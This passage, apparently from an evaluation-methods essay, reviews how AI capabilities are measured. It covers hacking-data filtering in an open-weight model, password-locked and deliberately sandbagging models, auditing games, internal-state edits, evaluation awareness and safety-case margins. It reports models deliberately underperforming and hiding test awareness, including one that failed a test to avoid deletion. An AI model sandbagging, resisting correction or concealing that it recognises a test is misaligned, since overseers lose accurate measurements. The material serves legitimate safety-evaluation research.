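The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published part of what such a test would need. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). According to Maier's detailed account of the announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. For the public release, the company removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

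It then compared the released model with a version trained without those cuts. Each model had three attempts per task to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in real software. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Moonshot's figures of 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, both open-weight models.

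The effect of the cuts may be even smaller than it looks. All four percentages are what a test of 21 tasks would give, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. If the test was that small, removing the data cost the model two tasks, which could be chance. (A test with 42 or 63 tasks would fit the figures too.)

The version without the cuts is a useful comparison model, but Moonshot doesn't seem to have fine-tuned the released model on the removed material, which would show how easily somebody could restore the lost ability. Neither Maier nor Constantin mentions any attempt. The released model is already at 81%, though, so an attacker may not need to restore anything.

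The jump from K3 is more worrying. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more *post-training*, the training that follows pretraining. K3 scored 33.3% on this benchmark as released, and further training took its successor to 81% even without the security material. Moonshot hasn't published how much computation this took, and few outsiders could probably match it. Still, a released model can score far below what the same base can reach. The jump also fits OpenAI's diagnosis that gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was a poor agent. Training on 264 security challenges did little to fix that in gpt-oss, whereas K3.1 Pro's training covered hundreds of kinds of task.

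Moonshot justifies the release mostly by arguing that it adds little risk. According to Maier, the company doesn't want open-weight models to push the limits of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its own figures, K3.1 Pro is also slightly behind DeepSeek's open-weight model. Even if both comparisons are correct, the absolute risk from a model that solves 81% of these tasks could still be high.

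Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. On the launch page, Amazon (2026) lists results for coding, science and professional work, compares Ergo with seven other open-weight models, and tells customers they can customise it with their own data. None of the listed results comes from a test for dangerous abilities, before or after fine-tuning. Amazon may have run such tests and reported them elsewhere, but an outsider can't estimate from these results what a hostile user could train Ergo to do.

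OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a similar study of any newer open-weight model. Its 2025 results apply to gpt-oss and to the training methods available at the time, and anyone can now retrain the model with better methods.

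## Can a model hide its ability from tests that train it?

A model that scores badly even after training on unseen text may have learned little from it, or it may have learned a lot and be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). So far, training has been good at exposing sandbagging. In several experiments, researchers built models that hid an ability, and training on a few worked examples of the task, sometimes just one, restored it. A model that sandbags without having been built to might be harder to expose.

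Sandbagging makes a lower bound too low but leaves it valid, because a model can't score above its real ability by holding back. It also makes any inference from the size of a gain unreliable. In the invented example, the closed-book score rose from 27% to 41% after light fine-tuning. A sandbagging model that had learned as much might score 29%, and the evaluator would conclude that it had learned almost nothing from the papers. Conversely, if the model could already answer the questions and training merely stopped it from sandbagging, the evaluator would mistake the rise to 41% for learning.

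### Hiding knowledge and avoiding learning

The studies below all use models that hide an ability they already have. A model trained on a paper it hasn't seen before might instead deliberately fail to learn from it. A low score would then correctly describe what the model could do at that moment, because it would have no hidden knowledge. But the estimate of what it could learn would be too low if it learned far more from the same paper when somebody else trained it. None of these studies tested deliberate failure to learn, so their success in recovering hidden abilities doesn't show that training would overcome it.

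### Models that need a password

To test ways of exposing a hidden ability, researchers need a model that certainly has one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by fine-tuning them on a strong model's answers to prompts that contained a password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. The resulting *password-locked models* perform well only when the prompt includes the password. The researchers measured each model's real ability with the password, then checked how much of that ability various kinds of training could recover without it.

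The four main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. In the coding test, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights imitated Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, unless the prompt contained the password.

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good worked answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a long answer is more informative and harder to memorise than a choice among four options. The small number of examples fits the earlier account of elicitation.

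Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that the lock had never covered did little to unlock them. When the worked answers came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password, however many examples they trained on. An evaluator whose best examples fall short of the model's hidden ability may therefore set the lower bound too low.

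Sometimes an evaluator has no worked answers but can tell whether an answer is right. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning for this case. In one, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model produced few correct answers to learn from because it was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics. A model that is right 1% of the time will produce about six correct answers in 640 attempts, but one that is right only 0.01% of the time has about a 6% chance of producing any.

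A lock added by fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to remove. To check, the researchers trained models with only 18 million weights on a toy task. Some learned the password rule from the start of training, and others only in later fine-tuning. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of techniques in *The Elicitation Game*, on password-locked models and on models protected by circuit breaking. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities in that study, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. *Activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal representations while it runs, failed.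 Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

### A contest between two teams

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding ability. An outside evaluator doesn't know this, and a model that isn't hiding any ability may also improve with a little training. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic tested this harder situation in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025).

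A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of similar size, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. They could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, which they knew to be honest, but not with the other four. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal representations, but couldn't train the models. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could train them. The table gives the blue team's probability that each model was sandbagging.

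| Model | What the red team had made | Before training was allowed | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests, imitating Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

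The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. The rules required a probability of at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model, which probably made the stated probabilities more extreme. After the first phase, the blue team was confident that only Cedar should be deployed.

Cedar was hard to spot because the red team had trained it to match Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities for every possible next word, so its mistakes looked like those of an honest weak model. The blue team had expected a more capable model, so they found even Yew suspicious, although it behaved exactly like the reference model. Prompting also misled them, since some honest models improved more with a new prompt than Cedar did.

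Linear probes trained to detect deception gave the best evidence in the first phase. They correctly singled out Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

Training was much more effective. For each test, the blue team repeatedly fine-tuned the suspect model on one transcript of Claude solving a problem. Cedar's scores rose sharply, always exceeding its scores with the password. The team ran out of time before trying this with hacking exercises, which is why Oak went undetected. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so well over half of the gain from training can't have come from removing the sandbagging.

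Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Some of the gains from training are probably inflated, because the blue team kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test. Since honest models can also improve, training is an unreliable way to detect sandbagging. This matters much less for a bound, because the higher score is the better lower bound whether the model had been hiding its ability or just needed practice. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the test task to remove possible sandbagging, without first trying to find out whether it is happening.

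Training on one task doesn't always reveal the ability a model is hiding on another. Oak's score on the hacking exercises hardly changed after training on other tasks, whereas one worked science question raised Cedar's by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged broadly. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't raise any of their scores. It had helped in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, but that model was openly refusing, while Cedar and Oak gave plausible wrong answers.

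Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals, which might adapt to the evaluator's methods. But such a model might also be easier to catch, if it has to reason in writing about when to hold back. Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, all the tests had clear right answers, and only one blue team took part. So the results are good evidence that one worked example can be enough to unlock a model, but they don't show how often it would be.

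### Editing a model's internal state

Research published between August and November 2026 has added ways to expose a hidden ability without changing the weights. The method that Le and colleagues tested, *reference-grafting*, works on the representation h inside a layer. The evaluator first records h when the model is answering honestly and again when it is sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. While the model answers new questions, the method replaces h with

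h − (h · v)v + t\*v,

where t\* is the average position of the honest representations along v. The rest of h stays the same.

In one small Qwen model, the sandbagging state was at −28 along this direction and the honest state was at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the model's state about 61% of the way to the honest one, to roughly +31, and then jumped. Setting the position to zero, a common alternative, covers only 29% of the distance and recovered 26% of the hidden performance. Le and colleagues think this threshold explains why steering often failed in earlier work.

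Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, matching fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found with grade-school science questions also recovered hidden answers to WMDP questions. But directions didn't transfer between models made to sandbag in different ways (by a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning), and the method failed on circuit-broken models.

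The evaluator also needs examples of the model answering honestly, and in the password experiments those came from using the password. With a real sandbagger, an evaluator would have to find another situation in which the model was known to be honest, which could be very difficult.

Estimates from internal edits like this are not upper bounds in the sense used here, although Le and colleagues describe them that way, following an argument by Che and colleagues. Recovering 100% of the gap means matching the score the model gets with the password, and Cedar and Oak both exceeded that score after one worked example.

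In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information between words. They ran four models on 400 MMLU questions, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They linked heads whose outputs varied together, and found that heads in the same group had fewer links with each other when the model was sandbagging. In all 16 comparisons, switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the suppressed performance, on average, than switching off random heads. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. This method also requires examples of both honest answers and sandbagging.

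All these edits need access to the model's weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes, about a similar method, that supervised fine-tuning already brings out hidden ability when the weights are available. Internal edits are therefore mainly useful when nobody can write correct worked answers to fine-tune on. They can also serve as a check on fine-tuning, since one method may work on a model where the other fails.

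### Models that are harder to unlock

If a test model reveals its hidden knowledge easily, eliciting that knowledge is little evidence that the same method would work on more resistant models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) sets three requirements for a better test model. The model should withhold knowledge only on tasks where the person checking it would also fail, keep withholding it when someone tries to elicit it, and still demonstrably have it.

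Finke and colleagues had a model look for security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code, with a weaker model standing in for the human checker. They collected 250 flaws that the checker reliably found and 250 that it usually missed but the stronger model could usually find. They then trained the stronger model to report only the easy flaws. Its reasoning, which the checker couldn't see, often named the hard flaw that it left out of its report, so the researchers could be sure that it hadn't lost the ability to find them.

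The researchers also trained the model to withstand some of the methods they expected evaluators to use. By their own assessment, the model resists prompting but only partly resists further training. The training attacks were quite limited, and included 64 steps on ordinary chat, 16 steps on chat in the style of a pirate, and two steps on the weaker model's answers to the hard problems. None of the attacks trained the model on *correct* answers to hard problems, which is the kind of training that worked on Cedar and Oak. This omission fits the situation being studied, because a checker who can't find the hard flaws can't supply correct answers. But it also means that the model's resistance isn't evidence that training on good worked examples would fail.

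### Why fixed text is harder to resist

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) made models that resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out an ability they were suppressing. Training these models on worked examples quickly restored their performance.

The general reason for the difference is where the training data comes from. In supervised training, the trainer chooses a text y to follow a prompt x. Each update then changes the weights θ so as to increase

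log p(y | x, θ),

the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text. The model trains on y whether or not it would ever have written it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes y itself, and a reward determines how strongly the update reinforces it. The trainer still controls the reward, but the model's behaviour determines which answers there are to reward.

An evaluator who suspects sandbagging should include some supervised training on good answers from another source. In part of its worst-case study, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on another model's successful hacking solutions. This barely raised gpt-oss's score, which is some evidence that it wasn't hiding an ability to hack.

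A model still has some influence over what it learns from fixed text, because the effect of each update depends on the model's current weights. The work on data filtering showed that one model can be slower to fine-tune than another with at least as much knowledge. Jang and colleagues note that a model could, in effect, sandbag training by deliberately learning poorly. But they are discussing reinforcement learning, and their test models hid abilities they already had, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could do the same when trained on a fixed collection of papers.

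Training on unseen text has another weakness. A scientific paper contains facts but doesn't demonstrate how to answer the evaluator's questions, so a model could learn everything in the papers and still give wrong answers in the test. The evaluator can reduce this risk by training the model on the papers first and then on at least one correct answer to a question like those in the test. For a fair comparison, a copy of the model that hasn't seen the papers should be trained on the same answers.

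A model that rewrites the papers it will be trained on can also regain some influence over its training. In Active Reading, the model writes its own training text, which worked slightly better than text from a larger model. If a model is suspected of hiding its ability, it would be safer to have a trusted model do the rewriting, or at least to try both. Even careful training may not carry over to the real test. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model might perform well wherever it recognises that it is in training and continue to sandbag elsewhere.

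### How often do models suspect a test?

To hold back only during evaluations, a model would have to recognise them, and current models often do. Some knowledge tests are easy to recognise because few other uses of a model look like a long series of four-choice questions about virology.

In audits of its models' behaviour, Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test *and* letting that affect a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found these signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

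A model can suspect that it is being tested without sandbagging. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models in safety tests at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted performance in opposite directions. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were feigning good behaviour for the tests.

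A newer model may react differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that its author calls tentative. When a line was added to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed. Neither study measured hidden ability. But if a model stops cheating because it suspects it is being tested, its score on a capability benchmark could fall even if it hides nothing it can legitimately do.

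There is still little direct evidence that models sandbag on their own initiative. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that models could sandbag when prompted to, but found no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. Models have done it in contrived situations, however. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

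*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a similar test. The prompt tells the model that it has answered ten questions correctly, and that any model with more than ten correct answers will undergo training to remove dangerous abilities. If the model then gets the next question wrong on purpose, it is willing to sandbag under those conditions. This doesn't show that it is sandbagging on any particular evaluation, according to the paper.

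An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning may still miss sandbagging, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In AISI tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that IAPS cites, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed this in 11%. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), an AISI technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and others, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

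## What does an evaluation cover once later learning is counted?

A closed-book score measures how one set of weights performs on one test, and it applies only as long as nobody changes the weights. People usually want to draw a much broader conclusion from it, such as that nobody could use the model to cause a certain kind of harm. *Evaluation coverage* is the range of later uses of a model, and changes to it, that a test result supports conclusions about. A closed-book test has narrow coverage because it doesn't show what the model could do if a user gave it a new paper or trained it on a thousand of them.

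### Five conditions

The claim that "the model lacks this capability" leaves out almost everything a reader would need to check it. A usable claim names the model, the text that the evaluators gave it, the method they used, the budget they spent and the date. For one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, it might become:

In 2025, researchers took a model with 6.9 billion weights, trained on filtered data, and fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The fine-tuning cost about $50 in computing. Afterward, the model still scored well below the version trained on unfiltered data when tested on the subject of the removed text.

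The longer claim is weaker but much more useful, because readers can see that it doesn't cover a $5,000 run or training on rewritten versions of the text. It also doesn't cover putting the text in the prompt, which worked well on these models.

A success covers more than a failure does. If a model reaches a score s with a certain text and budget, somebody with more text, more money or a later start can repeat the procedure, ignore the extras, and also score at least s. A failure covers only the procedures that the evaluators tried, and a better method might succeed even on a smaller budget.

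### Matching the tests to the access

The tests an evaluation needs depend on what users' access lets them do with the model. The table marks a kind of test "needed" when it matches something users could do with that access.

| Access | Closed-book | Text supplied | Search | Fine-tuning within the provider's limits | Unrestricted training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat only | Needed | Needed | – | – | – |
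| Chat with search | Needed | Needed | Needed | – | – |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | Needed | Needed | Needed, if the tuned model can search | Needed | – |
| Downloaded weights | Needed | Needed | Needed | – | Needed |

A closed-book test fills the first column of the table and leaves the other nine cells marked "needed" empty. It doesn't complete any row, because even someone with only a chat window can paste in a paper.

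Evaluators should also give the open-book tests to a model they have fine-tuned on the missing text, because training and retrieval together can beat either alone. If they fine-tune through a provider, they should keep the provider's checks on customers' data switched on, so that they measure what customers can do. If they doubt that the checks will hold, they should also repeat the test without them.

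The last row is the hardest to fill. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that people can alter downloaded models in many ways besides fine-tuning, such as merging two models or deleting some of the weights. Researchers have hardly tested whether defences against tampering withstand these other changes. At the time of writing, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

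Human experts search the web better than non-experts do, so a model that lacks background in a subject might also be bad at searching for information about it. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models on complex, realistic tasks, which leaves a gap in the search column. A developer who filters training data therefore can't yet say how much protection is left once the model can search.

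A model can also move to the bottom row without its developer's consent, if somebody steals the weights.

### How a result goes out of date

A result can expire even if nobody touches the model. Write Tₜ for the text that is public at date t, and Pₜ for the procedures that people know by then. The best score that anyone could reach in practice with a model M and a budget B is

R(t) = the maximum of S(p(M, Tₜ)) over all procedures p in Pₜ that cost no more than B at that date.

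R never falls as long as people keep the old texts and methods and prices don't rise. It rises when somebody publishes a useful paper, finds a better way to train, or makes computing cheaper. Acquirable capability, as defined earlier, is the maximum over all procedures, including ones nobody has found yet. For a fixed body of text, R can reach that maximum but not exceed it.

The rise can be large. If an evaluator had tested Llama 3.1 8B in 2024 by training it on repeated Wikipedia articles, the estimate would have been 50 points below the score that Active Reading reached a year later with the same weights and articles.

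The effect of falling prices is easier to predict. Suppose that a run that restores some missing knowledge costs $8,000, and the people of concern can spend $1,000. If the price halves every year (an invented rate), they can afford the run in three years.

An evaluator should retest a model when someone publishes a substantial body of text on the subject, especially if it supplies a step that the model was missing. The evaluator should also retest when someone finds a training method that teaches a similar model much more for the same money, when an outsider gets a higher score than the original evaluation did, or when the developer adds search, a longer context window or a fine-tuning service. Since nobody reads everything, it also makes sense to set a fixed date for the next test.

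A full retest every few weeks would be expensive. An evaluator could instead put new papers in the old model's context window fairly cheaply, and fine-tune the model only if its score rises by more than chance would explain. This screen would miss gains from better training methods, so someone would still have to follow that research.

If a retest finds a problem in an open-weight model after release, the developer can only warn people about it, and so has to allow in advance for text and methods that don't exist yet.

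### The argument that a model is safe because it is unable

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Railway and nuclear plant operators write them, and some AI developers have started to. The simplest kind is an *inability argument*, which is the claim that a model is safe because it couldn't cause a given harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one by listing capability "red lines" and giving evidence that the model hasn't crossed them, but doesn't claim that such a case would be sound.

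Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give a much more detailed inability argument for hacking. They begin with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. One branch concerns a person with some technical background who isn't a security expert and wants to attack critical infrastructure. Capture-the-flag exercises stand in for the real attack, and the pass mark is based on how well people at different skill levels do without the model. The branch holds if the non-expert can't use the model to reach the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

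Simplified, with H as the pass mark, the argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who could cause the harm with the model's help could also score at least H on the stand-in tasks with its help.
2. The score in the evaluation was below H.
3. The evaluators got at least as much out of the model as the people of concern could.
4. Therefore those people couldn't cause the harm with the model's help.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps. Step 1 can fail if the exercises are a poor substitute for real attacks, but acquirable capability puts step 3 in doubt. Even if evaluators elicit everything a model can do today, step 3 will be false if somebody later teaches the model what it lacked.

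Goemans and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They count fine-tuning and a web browser as part of thorough elicitation, so their template already covers some teaching. They also raise the objection that a state might have a private collection of software flaws and fine-tune a model on it better than the evaluators could. The objection applies much more broadly to public text the model hasn't seen, because novices can get that text too and some of it may be written only after the test.

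For the most thorough standard of testing, evaluators are advised to keep improving prompts, software and fine-tuning until the gains tail off. That is good practice, but gains may level off because of limits in the method rather than in the model, as happened when Lin and colleagues trained a model on generated questions.

### Adding a safety margin

Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds as a way to deal with better data and undisclosed methods. In effect, the developer adds a margin m to the measured score s and requires

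s + m < H.

Step 3 then only needs to hold approximately. The evaluators may have missed something, as long as the people of concern can't score more than m points higher than the evaluators did.

This repair works only if m is big enough, and a margin is a poor substitute for an obvious test. Suppose H is 60%, and take the earlier invented scores of 27% closed-book and 78% open-book. A developer who ran only the closed-book test and added 20 points would get 47% and declare the model safe, but covering the open-book score would have taken more than 50 points. Once the developer has run the open-book and fine-tuning tests, the margin has to cover only what those tests missed.

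One way to choose m is to look at how far past evaluations fell short. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that evaluators return to ten older models two years after testing them. For each, they subtract their original best score from the best that anyone has since reached on the same budget, and the gaps run from 3 to 25 points. A margin of 25 points would have been enough for all ten. If the next model's gap is a draw from the same distribution, the chance that it is the largest of the eleven, and so exceeds the margin, is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

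That is a forecast with a stated chance of failure, which is more than most evaluations offer, but it isn't an upper bound. The next gap may differ from past ones, especially if training methods are improving quickly. One past gap was 66 points, which GPT-4 Turbo gained from better supporting software, and few developers would accept a margin that large.

Some leading models are already too capable to leave a margin for later learning. OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, so it can't argue that the model is safe because it can't hack, and has to rely on safeguards. Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks an ability now matter most for less capable models. Many of those are open-weight, which makes later learning hardest to prevent.

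### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced models. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary and says its safety chapter concerns only a limited number of developers. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

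Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires signatories to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and minimise the risk of sandbagging. The listed examples of how to do this include fine-tuning, tools and extra computation during the test. At a minimum, evaluators must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant scenario, as well as the tools and supporting software that the model is likely to have in use.

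Appendix 3.2 doesn't specify what text to fine-tune on, but if the people in a developer's scenario could train the model on public papers, evaluators seem to need to do the same to match their capabilities. The chapter also lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, and safety measures must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. A developer who filters out hazardous knowledge and then publishes the weights would have trouble meeting that standard with a closed-book score.

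Measure 4.1 requires signatories to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation and for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The measure also lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as a consideration, which fits the method of looking at past gaps. The margin must be appropriate, but the measure doesn't specify its size.

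The chapter also requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for calling a model acceptable "would no longer hold", and to update their report if one of those conditions occurs. A developer could list the publication of certain missing papers, or a training method that restores filtered knowledge for less than a stated sum. Other grounds for an update include further training, new tools, and developments that undermine the earlier tests.

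A developer's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months. One exception is a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, its tools and resources) haven't changed. That exception is risky because a model with fixed weights can look unchanged while new papers and methods increase what it could learn. The other grounds for an update still apply, but they lead to one only if somebody notices them.

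A second shortcut has a similar weakness. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, partly because it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and then skip outside evaluation. But two models with equal scores may differ a lot in how quickly they learn, as Lee and colleagues found with Korean. The chapter doesn't allow the shortcut if the developer knows of a difference that could foreseeably raise the risk, but a developer who has never run a fine-tuning test is unlikely to know of one.

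### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI comes closest to the position taken here. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound. It plans to run "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, and, less often, more rigorous "Deep Dives". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists sandbagging among its "Research Categories", which are possible severe risks for which the company is still developing threat models and elicitation techniques. In May, OpenAI (2026) described this framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

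Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind will consider a model's risk acceptable if the model hasn't reached any of the listed capability levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. When testing for those levels, the company aims to use suitable supporting software, computation and "other augmentations". Fine-tuning isn't named there, though it could count as an augmentation. The company also sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, which leaves a safety buffer. It acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than it does, and that this calls for caution.

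Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier reasoning. This condition depends on changes to the model, so a new paper or fine-tuning method wouldn't trigger a repeat. The company has other ways to react, since it monitors models after release and may run its warning tests more often if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is too small.

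Anthropic used to rely on distance from a threshold as well. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model with standard protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* dates a substantial rewrite of the policy to February 2026. In the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. It says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one.

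Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluations of each model it covers, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The rules for these reports don't require fine-tuning or any other form of elicitation. But for the most dangerous biological and chemical abilities, Anthropic recommends that developers also consider what well-resourced attackers could do with stolen or modified weights. An argument about modified weights is unlikely to be strong without some fine-tuning tests.

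### Couldn't people just read the papers?

Someone who can feed public text to a model can also read it, so one might object that the danger lies in the text and the model adds none by learning it. This objection seems right when the person already has the one paper that matters and understands it. An open-book quiz with questions taken straight from an abstract therefore provides little evidence about added danger.

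The objection is weaker when the useful knowledge is spread over many papers. A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, at three-quarters of a word per token, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read them. A model can read them in minutes, pick out what is relevant to a question, translate the jargon and answer follow-up questions. A beginner may not know which papers to look for. In hacking, a model can also do the work itself, so it hardly matters whether the user could have read the same material.

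It is less clear whether models combine and explain unfamiliar text well enough for this to matter. On CL-bench, models often misapplied what they had read, and a beginner would struggle to spot such errors. A fair test would give two groups of people the same papers and let only one group use the model. Researchers have run a similar test for practical biology, using the whole web instead of a fixed set of papers.

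### The trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work.

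The tasks used harmless materials to model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%).

There were some signs that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction in success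 to more than a doubling.

So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Still, more than nine in ten of the people who had access to leading models failed to finish the core tasks, even though those models already outperformed experts on some written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model or other resource, perhaps because video shows techniques that are hard to put into words. In the DNA task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the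 models more didn't do better at growing cells. So an evaluator who raises a model's score on written biology questions by 40 points can't assume a similar gain in the laboratory.

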